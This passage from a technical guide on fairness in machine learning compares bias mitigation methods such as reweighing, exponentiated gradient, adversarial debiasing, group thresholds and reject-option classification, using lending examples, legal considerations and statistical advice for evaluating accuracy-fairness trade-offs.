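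Step 2 is the reduction. Suppose the constraint against approving too many men has a weight of 0.3 and the other constraints have a weight of zero. Each classification error adds 1 to the total penalty. Men are 60% of the data, so approving a man adds 0.3/0.6 − 0.3 = 0.2 to the penalty. Approving a woman raises the overall approval rate without raising the men's rate, so it subtracts 0.3.

| | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing | Training label | Weight |
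|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man who repaid | 0.2 | 1 | approve | 0.8 |
| Man who defaulted | 1.2 | 0 | refuse | 1.2 |
| Woman who repaid | −0.3 | 1 | approve | 1.3 |
| Woman who defaulted | 0.7 | 0 | refuse | 0.7 |

The training label is whichever decision has the lower loss, and the weight is the difference between the two losses. This is an ordinary weighted classification problem, so the base model needs no information about fairness. A large fairness adjustment can also reverse labels. If the adjustment lowers the loss for approving women by 1.2, approving a woman who defaulted has a loss of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the algorithm trains the model to approve her.

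For equalized odds, the cost adjustments depend on the true outcome as well as the group. Agarwal and colleagues note that this version can produce the weights used in reweighing. In the example, adjustments of 0.25 for men who repaid, 0.5 for men who defaulted, −1 for women who repaid and −0.33 for women who defaulted give exactly the four weights in the reweighing table. Reweighing can therefore be seen as a single guess at the right weights, which the reduction would then correct.

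#### Why the result is a randomised classifier

In the example, the job rule has the lowest L until the penalty for approving too many men reaches about 1.96. Above that, the best classifier is the opposite rule, which approves people without full-time jobs and so favours women. No penalty produces a classifier in between, so the algorithm switches between the two rules.

Averaging the models solves this problem. Suppose the lender wants a gap of at most 20 points. A single rule that uses only the job either has a gap of 38 points or gives everyone the same answer, which is wrong for 50 people. If the lender applies the job rule with probability 3/4 and the opposite rule with probability 1/4, it approves 62% of men and 43% of women, and is wrong for 35 people on average. The final classifier is a set of models, each with a probability, and it draws one at random using those probabilities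 for each prediction.

This is awkward in lending because, as *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) points out, a refused applicant could apply again and get a different answer. The lender could prevent this by fixing the random draw for each applicant, but two people with identical records could still get different decisions. The lender also has to store all the models, which *FIFA* (2022) gives as a reason to avoid the method for very large models.

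Agarwal and colleagues offer grid search as a deterministic alternative. It tries a range of penalty weights for the fairness constraints, trains one model for each, and lets the user choose the model with the trade-off they prefer. With two groups, the search has one dimension for demographic parity and two for equalized odds. With four groups, it has three and six, which takes too much computation. Grid search also can't find a compromise that requires mixing models. In the example, it could not reach a gap of 19 points with 35 errors.

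#### Settings, guarantees and overfitting

The main tuning parameter, ε, limits how far each group's rate can be from the overall rate, so the gap between two groups can be as large as 2ε, as Defrance and colleagues state in their information sheet on grid search. The reduction needs the sensitive attribute in training but not at prediction time. The version in Fairlearn's *Mitigation* guide also requires a base model that accepts weights.

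Agarwal and colleagues proved that the result has close to the lowest possible error for the chosen constraint, with some slack because the training data are only a sample. For most kinds of classifier, the slack in a group's constraint shrinks roughly with the square root of the group's size, so a group with a quarter as many people has about twice the slack. They assume that the algorithm can find the best classifier for each weighted problem, which is rarely certain for neural networks or boosted trees.

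Overfitting can make the constraint useless. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) applied Fairlearn's reduction to a decision tree that fitted the Adult training data perfectly. The gap in true positive rates was zero on the training data and 8.8 points on the test data. With a perfect fit, every group has a true positive rate of 100% in training, so the reduction has no violation to correct. A random forest had the same problem, with a test gap of 7.5 points. Limiting the depth of the trees should help, because the constraint only works if the model's mistakes on the training data resemble its mistakes on new people. Demographic parity is less vulnerable, since a model that copies unequal labels perfectly still has unequal selection rates.

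### Adversarial debiasing

Adversarial debiasing, another in-processing method, trains two models at once. A predictor estimates the outcome, and an adversary tries to guess the sensitive attribute from the predictor's output. If even a strong adversary can't do better than it would without that output, the predictions are independent of the group. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, choose the fairness criterion by changing what the adversary sees:

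- For demographic parity, it sees only the prediction.
- For equalized odds, it sees the prediction and the true outcome.
- For equal opportunity, it sees the prediction, but trains only on people with a positive outcome.

The "prediction" here is the predictor's numerical score, because training by gradients requires an output that changes smoothly.

Let L_P be the predictor's loss and L_A the adversary's loss. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the weights increases it fastest, so ordinary training moves the weights in the opposite direction. At each step, the adversary updates its own weights to reduce L_A. The predictor replaces its usual gradient ∇L_P with

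∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A,

where all the gradients are with respect to the predictor's weights. The middle term removes the part of the update that lies along the adversary's gradient, so that improving the predictions doesn't also help the adversary. The last term actively increases the adversary's loss, and α controls how strongly.

Suppose the predictor has two weights, with ∇L_P = (3, 1) and ∇L_A = (2, 0). Ordinary training would reduce both weights in proportion to (3, 1), which would improve the predictions but also make the group easier to guess. The projection is (3, 0), so with α = 0.1 the formula gives (3, 1) − (3, 0) − (0.2, 0) = (−0.2, 1). The first weight rises slightly and the second falls, which reduces the predictor's loss and increases the adversary's. If α were 0.5, the formula would give (−1, 1), and the predictor's loss would increase too.

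The method works for any predictor trained by gradients, such as logistic regression or a neural network, but not for ordinary decision trees. Zhang and colleagues also designed it to work when the prediction is a number. The method needs the sensitive attribute in training, but at prediction time only if the attribute is one of the features.

In their test on Adult, adding the adversary left the true positive rate for women at 55% and lowered the rate for men from 63% to 57%. The false positive rate rose from 2% to 6% for women and fell from 9% to 7% for men. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. This nearly achieved equalized odds, but mostly by levelling down, since men with high incomes became less likely to get a correct prediction and women with high incomes were no more likely to get one than before.

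The method's weak point is training. Zhang and colleagues proved that a predictor that converges against a good enough adversary satisfies the fairness criterion, but they acknowledge that most neural networks violate the proof's assumptions. At first their own models got stuck, and were often closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. They got better results by increasing α in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps while reducing the step size even faster. They still describe the method as "hard to get right and often touchy".

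Fairlearn's *Adversarial Mitigation* guide lists several ways training can fail. The weights can diverge, the predictor can give everyone the same answer (mode collapse), or the adversary can become so much better than the predictor that the gradients almost vanish. In the guide's first example on Adult, which aims for demographic parity, the model predicts a low income for 98% of women and 48% of men. After tuning, the figures are 74% and 87%. The gap falls from 50 points to 13 and reverses direction, although the code was supposed to stop at less than 3. The guide recommends slow training, small networks and regular checks on validation data. Those checks should include the selection rates, because a collapsed model satisfies demographic parity perfectly.

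### Group-specific thresholds

The simplest post-processing method sets a separate approval threshold for each group. Suppose that a model gives five applicants in each group these probabilities of repaying:

| | Scores | Approved at 0.5 | Group threshold | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 | 4 of 5 | 0.65 | 3 of 5 |
| Group 2 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.45, 0.3, 0.2 | 2 of 5 | 0.40 | 3 of 5 |

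With a single threshold of 0.5, the selection rates are 80% and 40%. The group thresholds make both rates 60% by refusing the person in group 1 who scored 0.6 and approving the person in group 2 who scored 0.45. If the scores are accurate, this reduces the expected number of repaid loans by only 0.15. Kamiran and Calders explain that the loss is small at first because moving a threshold changes the decisions the model is least certain about. Larger changes affect people whose outcomes are clearer, so each further gain in fairness reduces expected repayments by more.

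The lender has to choose the common selection rate. Rates of 40% or 80% would also satisfy demographic parity here, but 60% is the most profitable if a good loan earns as much as a bad one loses. The lender can achieve demographic parity without knowing who repaid, but needs that information to check that the scores are accurate.

#### Equalized odds and the case for randomisation

Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because the groups must match on two rates. In the first section's example of twenty applicants, the model's true and false positive rates were 75% and 50% in group 1, and 40% and 20% in group 2. If the lender sees only the model's yes-or-no decisions and doesn't randomise, it can keep a group's decisions, reverse them, approve the whole group or refuse the whole group. With these options, both groups have the same pair of rates only if the lender approves everyone or refuses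 everyone.

Randomisation opens up the options in between. In the method of Hardt and colleagues, the final decision depends only on the model's decision and the person's group, so it has just four settings. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) describes each one as the probability of a positive answer for a particular combination of decision and group. Both the rates and the expected cost are linear in these four probabilities, so the best choice is the solution of a small linear program. If a default costs the lender twice as much as missing a good loan, the solution is:

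| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approval if the model said yes | 2/3 | 1 |
| Chance of approval if the model said no | 0 | 1/6 |
| True positive rate | 0.75 × 2/3 = 50% | 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 0.5 × 2/3 = 33% | 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/6 = 33% |

The expected cost, measured in missed good loans, rises from 9 to about 11.2, compared with 13 for refusing everyone and 14 for approving everyone. A randomly chosen third of the people in group 1 whom the model approved lose their loans, whether or not they would have repaid. If defaults and missed good loans cost the same, the solution is even cruder, and the lender approves all twenty applicants. So a lender should check the probabilities the program produces as well as whether the gaps have closed.

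With scores, the lender can choose a threshold for each group. Each threshold produces a pair of true and false positive rates, and plotting all the pairs for a group gives its ROC curve. Fixed thresholds can satisfy equalized odds only where the groups' curves meet, which may be only at the two ends, where the lender approves everyone or no one. Hardt and colleagues therefore allow two thresholds for a group. The lender refuses everyone below the lower one, approves everyone above the upper one, and approves people in between at random with a fixed probability. Equal opportunity requires only the true positive rates to match, so one fixed threshold per group is enough if the scores are fine-grained.

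#### What thresholds give up

Hardt and colleagues proved that if the score is the best possible estimate of the outcome's probability given all the features and the group, then adjusting it afterwards yields the best possible classifier under equalized odds. If the score is nearly the best, so is the result. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022), by contrast, concludes that in-processing with all the features generally does better than post-processing, and never does worse. The two results are compatible because a real score may give the same value to people whom the features could distinguish, and post-processing can't separate them. In-processing could separate them, but only if training finds the best model, and the examples of overfitting and instability make that doubtful. Theory therefore doesn't settle which family will do better on a real dataset.

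Thresholds fail when the lender estimates them from too little data or the wrong data. If only 20 people in a group repaid, each one changes the group's true positive rate by 5 points, so thresholds that look fair may be fitting noise. Scores from the training data are also misleading if the model has overfitted. Delaney and colleagues set their thresholds on held-out data. With the same type of decision tree as before, the gap in true positive rates on the test data was 1.1 points instead of 8.8, and accuracy was still 81%.

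When a new applicant's group is unknown, Delaney and colleagues train a second model to guess it and set a threshold for each guessed group. They choose these thresholds by measuring fairness between the true groups on held-out data, so the guesses don't have to be perfect, but the true groups must be known for that data.

### Reject-option classification

Reject-option classification changes decisions only where the model is uncertain. The name comes from systems that decline to decide close cases, but here the sensitive attribute decides them. For a score p and a margin m, the rule is:

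- If p is above 0.5 + m, approve.
- If p is below 0.5 − m, refuse.
- If p is in between, approve members of the disadvantaged group and refuse members of the advantaged group.

With m = 0.15, the uncertain band runs from 0.35 to 0.65. Of the ten applicants above, the rule refuses those in group 1 who scored 0.6 and 0.4, and approves those in group 2 who scored 0.6 and 0.45. Both selection rates are 60%. The decisions are the same as with the group thresholds because the rule amounts to a threshold of 0.5 + m for the advantaged group and 0.5 − m for the disadvantaged one. A single margin is easier to explain than two thresholds, but less flexible. Some implementations also search for a better centre than 0.5.

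The margin is the main tuning parameter, and the usual mistake is to make it too wide. With m = 0.25, the lender approves two people in group 1 and four in group 2, so the original 40-point gap reappears in the other direction. The method also depends on the scores being meaningful probabilities. An overconfident model puts almost everybody near 0 or 1, so a narrow band contains hardly anyone, and a band wide enough to change many decisions includes people with near-certain predictions. The lender must decide in advance which group is disadvantaged, which is difficult with several groups or when one group has the lower selection rate and another the lower true positive rate.

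Reject-option classification isn't random, so a person who applies twice with the same information gets the same decision. But it can't generally achieve equalized odds, because a single margin can't equalize both true and false positive rates across groups. Choosing the margin requires only scores and group membership if the goal is demographic parity, but reducing a gap in error rates also requires past outcomes.

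### What each method requires

Legal limits on using an applicant's group extend beyond race and sex. Kamiran and Calders point to the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which also covers religion, national origin, marital status and age. Using a person's group can be illegal even when it makes predictions more accurate. They cite a March 2011 European Court of Justice ruling that insurers could no longer charge women less than men from December 2012, despite evidence that male drivers had more accidents.

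This objection applies most strongly to group thresholds and reject-option classification, since two applicants with the same score can get different decisions purely because of their group. The disparate impact remover has a similar problem. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* assumes that the law forbids a decision-maker to use the sensitive attribute, but the repair needs that attribute to transform each applicant's features. Guessing the group instead of recording it may not help, because the decision would then depend on an estimate of someone's race or sex.

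Methods that use the attribute only in training avoid an explicit rule for each group, which is why Kamiran and Calders restrict their proposals to this type. The lender must still be allowed to collect the attribute, and must keep it out of the features. Zhang and colleagues show what happens otherwise by simulating a model whose features include the group and another variable correlated with it. Ordinary training gave the group a weight of +0.7. Adversarial debiasing for demographic parity changed this to −0.6, so the model offset the correlated feature by directly penalising the group that ordinary training had favoured.

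Even without using the protected attribute, a model can reach parity by rewarding proxies for it. The reduction's opposite rule helped women as a group because fewer of them had full-time jobs, but it rejected every woman with one. A lender should ask a lawyer whether the relevant law permits this before comparing methods, since the answer may rule out half of the methods in the table.

| Method | Needed to fit it | Main setting | Needs the sensitive attribute at prediction time, with the legal risk this brings |
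|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | labels, groups, and a learner that accepts weights (or resampled data) | none | no, unless it is a feature |
| Disparate impact remover | groups, and numeric or ordered features | repair level λ | yes, to transform the features |
| Exponentiated gradient | labels, groups, and a base model that accepts weights | allowed violation ε | no, unless it is a feature |
| Adversarial debiasing | labels, groups, and a model trained by gradients | strength α and the training schedule | no, unless it is a feature |
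| Group thresholds | scores or decisions, groups, and labels for equalized odds | the common selection rate or error rates | yes, or a guess at it |
| Reject-option classification | reliable probabilities, groups, and labels for error-rate criteria | margin m | yes |

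## Scoring the trade-off between accuracy and fairness

Once a lender has ruled out the methods its lawyers object to, it can run the others on its own data. Each combination of method, setting and data split produces an accuracy score and a fairness gap. The lender often has to compare hundreds of these pairs to choose one method and setting.

### Why one accuracy and one gap per method mislead

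The simplest summary is one accuracy figure and one fairness figure for each method. The table gives some of Li and colleagues' results on Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Each figure is an average over four base models and three splits. Macro recall is the mean of the true positive and true negative rates.

| | Accuracy | Macro recall | Gap in selection rates | Gap in true positive rates |
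|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 84.9% | 76.8% | 18.1 points | 9.6 points |
| Adversarial debiasing | 84.1% | 73.9% | 4.8 points | 21.8 points |
| Equalized odds post-processing | 82.6% | 73.9% | 10.5 points | 3.7 points |
| Reject-option classification | 77.6% | 78.1% | 3.6 points | 15.7 points |

Adversarial debiasing removes almost three quarters of the gap in selection rates and lowers accuracy by only 0.8 points, but it more than doubles the gap in true positive rates. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) uses a score that averages these two gaps with a third, the average odds difference. That average would hide both changes, because on the results of Li and colleagues it rises only from 12.1 points without mitigation to 12.8 with adversarial debiasing.

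Reject-option classification looks nearly useless to a lender who considers only accuracy. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of the Adult dataset in which 75.2% of people have a low income, so predicting a low income for everyone would be only 2.4 points less accurate than reject-option classification. But that constant prediction would have a macro recall of 50%, while reject-option classification reaches 78.1%, which is also higher than the macro recall without mitigation.

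Each row also reflects one choice of settings, and reject-option classification would have had different results with a narrower margin. If method A has an accuracy of 84% and a gap of 12 points, and method B has an accuracy of 80% and a gap of 4 points, the lender can't tell whether the difference comes from the methods or only from their settings.

### Drawing the trade-off curves

A trade-off curve avoids this problem because it shows the best accuracy a method reaches at each level of unfairness. To draw one for each method:

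1. Divide the data at random into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
2. Train every method with the same base model and the same tuning budget, for example 20 settings each. A method without settings, such as reweighing, contributes a single point.
3. For each limit on the gap, such as 2, 5 and 10 points, find the setting with the highest accuracy on the validation set among those that meet the limit.
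4. Measure the accuracy and the gap of the chosen models on the test set.
5. Repeat everything with new splits and random seeds, then plot the averages with confidence intervals.

The validation set matters because the best of many noisy results is partly due to chance. Suppose that 20 settings all have a true gap of 10 points, and that the test set measures each gap with an independent standard error of 3 points. The smallest of the 20 measured gaps will be about 4 points on average, so a researcher who uses the test set to pick the best setting will typically report a gap far below the true 10. A method tried with 100 settings is more likely to produce a small gap by chance than a method tried with five, which is one reason to give each method the same number of settings.

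The methods should also be tuned for the same target. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) tunes its own method and one rival by the quality of their trade-off curves on validation data. It tunes another rival, YOTO, on ordinary validation loss, because computing the whole curve after every round of training would take too long. This is understandable, but it puts YOTO at a disadvantage.

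#### Reducing a curve to one number

Researchers often summarize a curve by its hypervolume. With two measures, this is the area between the curve and a reference point that represents a bad result. A good reason to use it, given in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025), is that a curve that is better than another everywhere also has a larger hypervolume. If the curves cross, though, which one scores higher can depend on the reference point. Suppose method A offers two models, one with 84% accuracy and a 12-point gap and one with 80% accuracy and a 4-point gap, while method B offers a single model with 83% accuracy and a 6-point gap.

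| Reference point | Area for A | Area for B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% accuracy, gap of 20 points | 192 | 182 |
| 78% accuracy, gap of 20 points | 64 | 70 |

A distant reference point favours methods with extreme results. *FairRF* (2026) sets the reference point 0.5 beyond the worst value of each metric, which is a long way for metrics that run from 0 to 1. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* uses test results to decide which models belong on the curve, so some of the area is due to luck.

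*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* counts how many models each method contributes to a joint curve. This count can favour a method simply because it produces more models. A lender that knows the largest fairness gap it will accept can compare the methods' accuracies at that gap, without using any of these scores.

### Telling a real difference from noise

In *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) drew two trade-off curves for COMPAS by evaluating the same trained model on two different test sets. One curve looked clearly worse at accuracies between 62% and 66%.

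The size of the smallest group usually determines how noisy a measured fairness gap is. Suppose a test set has 800 men and 200 women, and a model approves loans for 50% of the men and 40% of the women. The standard error of the 10-point gap is √(0.5 × 0.5/800 + 0.4 × 0.6/200), or 3.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 18 points. A gap in true positive rates is even noisier, because it is calculated only from the people who would repay.

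Noise also makes fair models look unfair. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) cites research showing that many fairness metrics are statistically biased estimators. For example, if a model approves people in each of two groups with 50% probability, and the test set has 100 people from each group, the measured gap will average 5.6 percentage points, because chance differences in either direction count as unfairness. A lender can therefore still measure a gap on a small test set after a mitigation method has removed the real one.

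Taufiq and colleagues put confidence intervals around the best achievable curve. If a model's accuracy is at least 80% and its gap is at most 7 points, each with 97.5% confidence, then the smallest achievable gap at 80% accuracy is at most 7 points with 95% confidence. One of their intervals for accuracy extends √(ln(2/α)/(2n)) to either side of the measured value, where n is the number of people and 1 − α is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, this is 4.3 points for 1,000 people and 1.4 points for 10,000. To avoid training about 40 networks for each curve, they train one network that takes the strength of the fairness penalty as an input.

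They then used neural networks on four datasets to check how often existing methods gave results worse than the range of these intervals. The share was 45% for adversarial debiasing, 35% for a post-processing method and 21% for the exponentiated gradient reduction. Almost all the other results fell inside the intervals, so noise could explain their apparent distance from the best curve.

#### Statistical tests

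To compare two methods, a lender should run both on the same splits and calculate the difference between their scores on each split, since an unusually easy test set helps both. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses these paired differences. The Mann-Whitney test, which Chen and colleagues applied to 50 random splits, ignores the pairing, so it can miss small but consistent differences.

Neither test fully accounts for the overlap between splits. If every training set contains 70% of the data, any two share about 70% of their rows. Increasing the number of splits from 50 to 500 can make a tiny difference significant without adding any new applicants to the lender's data.

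Effect sizes can mislead for a similar reason. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, and Chen and colleagues call 0.8 or more a large effect. If accuracy varies between splits with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, a drop from 84.9% to 84.6% has a d of 1. That effect is large only relative to the variation between splits, so a comparison should also give the difference in percentage points.

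Testing many methods, metrics and groups produces false positives. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* corrects for this with the Holm-Bonferroni method. For 20 tests, the method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold.

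No correction helps if researchers leave out the unfavourable tests. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes how someone can choose the groups or the metric that give the desired answer, and compares choosing the groups to p-hacking. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) shows that choices about evaluation alone can give the same model vastly different fairness scores. Researchers can prevent most of this by choosing the metric, the groups and the largest acceptable gap before seeing any results.

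### Fairea's baseline

A model that gives everyone the same answer has no gap in selection rates, so any method can reduce the gap by making predictions less informative. Hort, Zhang and colleagues (2021) turned this into a minimum standard in *Fairea*. Their baseline replaces a random share of the original model's predictions with one constant label, normally the most common label in the data. The share rises from 10% to 100% in steps of 10%.

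Suppose that the original model has an accuracy of 0.85 and a selection-rate gap of 0.20, and that the constant classifier has an accuracy of 0.75 and no gap. If the share of replaced predictions is m, the expected results are:

accuracy = (1 − m) × 0.85 + m × 0.75

gap = (1 − m) × 0.20

Replacing half the predictions gives an accuracy of about 0.80 and a gap of about 0.10. A mitigation method with a gap of 0.10 beats this baseline if its accuracy is 0.82, but not if it is 0.78. In the second case, the lender would get higher accuracy and about the same gap by replacing half of its predictions at random.

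Fairea sorts results into five regions:

| Region | Accuracy | Gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | rises | falls | 0.86 and 0.15 |
| Good trade-off | falls | falls, and the result beats the baseline | 0.82 and 0.10 |
| Poor trade-off | falls | falls, but the result doesn't beat the baseline | 0.78 and 0.10 |
| Inverted trade-off | rises | rises | 0.86 and 0.25 |
| Lose-lose | falls | rises | 0.83 and 0.25 |

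Hort, Zhang and colleagues compared 12 bias mitigation methods with this baseline. The methods failed this very easy test in about half of cases. Both accuracy and fairness got worse in 34% of cases, and the trade-off was worse than the baseline in another 15%.

In the good region, Fairea scores a method by the area of the triangle between its point and the baseline. The method with an accuracy of 0.82 and a fairness value of 0.10 is 0.02 above the baseline in accuracy and 0.04 away from it in fairness, so its area is ½ × 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.0004. An accuracy of 0.84 would double both distances and quadruple the area to 0.0016. A ratio of two scores therefore exaggerates the difference between the methods.

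#### What beating the baseline means

The baseline is weak because it overwrites confident predictions as often as borderline ones. In the earlier example of group-specific thresholds, with five applicants in each group, the original model has an expected accuracy of 70.5%. Group thresholds close the gap and have an accuracy of 67.5%, while approving everyone gives 57.5%. A method with no gap and an accuracy of 60% would count as a good trade-off, even though it is 7.5 percentage points less accurate than moving two thresholds. Where the lender can legally use them, group thresholds on the same base model are a more demanding baseline.

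The baseline is also much stricter on some datasets than on others. On COMPAS, Li and colleagues' unmitigated models were 64.6% accurate, and the most common label covers 54.5% of people, so halving the gap by overwriting predictions lowers accuracy by about 5 points. On Bank Marketing, the most common label covers 87.3%. If a model is 90% accurate, halving the gap this way lowers accuracy by only 1.4 points, and a mitigation method has to lose less than that to beat the baseline. The percentage of "good" results therefore depends on which datasets a study includes.

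The baseline also depends on which constant replaces the predictions. Hort's published code for *Fairea* includes results for overwriting predictions with 0, 1 or random labels. In the example with accuracies of 0.85 and 0.75, using the less common label would reduce accuracy to 0.55 at the halfway point, and almost any method would beat that.

Some metrics don't work with the baseline. Chen and colleagues found that if performance means recall on the most common class, overwriting predictions can improve performance and fairness together, so there is no trade-off to compare methods against. They kept only five performance measures that cover both classes, such as accuracy and macro recall. But one of their four fairness metrics, the gap in error rates, causes a similar problem. In the Adult dataset, 31% of men and 11% of women have a high income, so predicting a low income for everyone produces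 a gap in error rates of 20 points. Ding and colleagues' logistic regression had a gap of about 12 points, so overwriting its predictions would make it less fair by this metric.

### Checking for levelling down

Neither trade-off curves nor Fairea can detect levelling down, because the gap between groups can shrink by the same amount whether one group gains or the other loses. A table of each group's selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate before and after mitigation shows which happened.

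McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, made such tables for a model that predicts which students at a college in Ontario will succeed, so that advisors can contact the others. One of their methods sets a separate threshold for each group so that it predicts success for about half of each. The table gives the rates by age, before and after:

| | Predicted to succeed | True positive rate | False positive rate |
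|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 78.7% → 48.0% | 93.8% → 63.1% | 43.0% → 12.1% |
| 25 to 35 | 91.5% → 49.7% | 97.9% → 57.8% | 62.1% → 12.5% |
| Over 35 | 91.2% → 48.9% | 96.6% → 56.3% | 66.8% → 15.5% |

The method reduces the largest gap in selection rates from 12.8 points to 1.7, but it also lowers the true positive rate by at least 30 points in every group, so the model wrongly marks many more successful students as at risk. The false positive rate also falls, so fewer struggling students go unnoticed. Whether students are worse off depends on which error does more harm and on how many students the advisors can see. The college can contact roughly 8–25% of students, but the method flags about half. Most of the damage comes from the 50% target that McConvey and colleagues chose when they adapted the method. A higher target would have done less damage.

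A lender should decide in advance which rates count as a benefit. A method that closes the gap between groups without improving the worse-off group's rate has levelled down, which means it closed the gap by making the better-off group's rate worse.

### The 2025 zero-sum study

*Software Fairness Dilemma*, from August 2025, makes this check on a large scale. Earlier studies of images and text found that mitigation often reduced performance for every group, and this paper tests whether the same happens with tabular data. It uses five datasets, which provide eight tasks with one sensitive attribute and three with two. It runs each task with four base models (logistic regression, a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network), for a total of 44 combinations of task and model.

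The study covers eight methods. Reweighing, adversarial debiasing and equalized odds post-processing are the most widely used. The other five come from software engineering:

- FairSMOTE generates artificial people to balance the groups and outcomes, and removes labels that it identifies as biased.
- LTDD removes the parts of each feature that are associated with the sensitive attribute.
- MAAT combines a model trained for performance with one trained for fairness.
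- FairMask replaces each person's recorded sensitive attribute with a prediction from the other features.
- MirrorFair trains one model on the original data and another on a copy with the sensitive attribute flipped, then combines their predictions.

Each method ran on 20 random splits per task. The 32 tasks with a single attribute give 256 combinations of method and task. The table shows the number of statistically significant changes.

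| | Rose | No significant change | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, advantaged group | 19 | 104 | 133 |
| Selection rate, disadvantaged group | 164 | 84 | 8 |
| True positive rate, advantaged group | 19 | 107 | 130 |
| True positive rate, disadvantaged group | 142 | 103 | 11 |
| False positive rate, advantaged group | 17 | 122 | 117 |
| False positive rate, disadvantaged group | 156 | 93 | 7 |

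Mitigation usually helped the disadvantaged group and often hurt the advantaged one. *Software Fairness Dilemma* calls this a zero-sum trade-off and concludes that levelling down doesn't occur in tabular data as it does in images and text. This may be because image models fit their training data almost perfectly and then generalize badly, whereas the tabular models had an average training error of 9% and showed the same pattern on training and test data. The paper also found that the more the gap between the groups narrowed, the more the disadvantaged group tended to gain and the advantaged group to lose.

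"Zero-sum" is only a loose description, because one group's gain rarely equals the other's loss. On average, equalized odds post-processing lowered the advantaged group's selection rate by 2.4 points and raised the disadvantaged group's by 4.4. Adversarial debiasing lowered the advantaged group's rate by 2.6 points but raised the disadvantaged group's by only 0.6.

The study's counts also imply some levelling down. Equalized odds post-processing significantly reduced the advantaged group's true positive rate in 19 of the 32 tasks, and did not significantly raise the disadvantaged group's rate in 18. These add up to 37, so both must have happened in at least five tasks. The lender therefore still needs to check its own data rather than rely on the average pattern.

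The study's choice to count a higher false positive rate as a benefit is also debatable. It makes sense for a defendant who avoids jail, but someone who gets a loan and then defaults may end up worse off.

Two sensitive attributes produce four groups, such as white men and non-white women. LTDD can't handle this case, which leaves 84 combinations of method and task. The least favoured group's selection rate rose in 57 of them and fell in 4, while the most favoured group's rose in 15 and fell in 41. The second most favoured group's rate rose in 23 and fell in 25.

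#### The proposed remedy

*Software Fairness Dilemma* proposes MirrorFairU, which applies MirrorFair only to the disadvantaged group and keeps the original predictions for everyone else. Compared with ordinary MirrorFair on the 32 tasks, MirrorFairU gave the advantaged group a higher selection rate in 19 and a lower one in 1. The disadvantaged group's selection rate was unchanged in 31. Accuracy was better in 2 tasks, worse in 2 and similar in the rest. Precision was worse in 6 tasks and never better.

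However, MirrorFairU scored worse than MirrorFair on the usual fairness metrics. The gap in selection rates was larger in 16 tasks and smaller in only 1. Suppose two groups' original selection rates are 50% and 30%. If MirrorFair changes them to 47% and 36%, the gap is 11 points. MirrorFairU would give 50% and 36%, a gap of 14 points. Ranking the methods by gap puts MirrorFairU second, although neither group has a lower selection rate than under MirrorFair.

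The study also tested lowering the disadvantaged group's threshold until its selection rate matched the advantaged group's. This reduced the selection-rate gap more than MirrorFair did in 19 tasks, but accuracy was worse in 24.

MirrorFairU avoids harming the advantaged group because it doesn't change that group's predictions, so its extra approvals add to the total. With one sensitive attribute, it raised the overall selection rate by 3.3 points, compared with 2.3 for MirrorFair. With two attributes, the increases were 8.1 and 6.4 points. A higher selection rate may be acceptable for bail decisions, but a lender with a fixed budget would have to refuse other applicants. The lender would also need to know each applicant's group to decide which model to use, which raises the same legal problem as group thresholds.

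### Signs of a faulty comparison

A reader can often spot these faults without rerunning any experiments:

- The researchers tuned on the test data. This is likely if they report the best of many settings but mention only a training set and a test set. It matters most for methods that are sensitive to their settings. *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021) found that, on a deliberately biased set of handwritten digits, methods worked only with certain settings.
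- The base models differ. If one method starts from boosted trees and another from logistic regression, the comparison partly measures the difference between those two. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) avoids this by giving its own method and a close rival the same base predictor.
- The winning model is nearly constant. Its selection rates are then close to 0% or 100% in every group, and its macro recall is close to 50%. In the student data, one method that McConvey and colleagues tested predicted success for 96% of women and 91% of men, and under stricter settings it gave every student the same prediction.
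- The result comes from one lucky split. Papers with this fault give no standard deviation or confidence interval. In one example in *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (2023), a single split of Adult suggested that an ordinary support vector machine outperformed a post-processing method, but the estimated probability that it really did was only 0.3. Random seeds can matter as much as splits, according to the studies that *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) reviews.
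- A group is too small to measure. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), some of the 20 test sets contained nobody from certain intersectional groups. A comparison should give the number of people in each group of the test set.
- The method favours the wrong group. McConvey and colleagues' version of reject-option classification treated the smallest group as disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for them more often, and the gap between them and domestic students grew from 16 to 21 points.

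## Which family does best on binary decisions from tabular data

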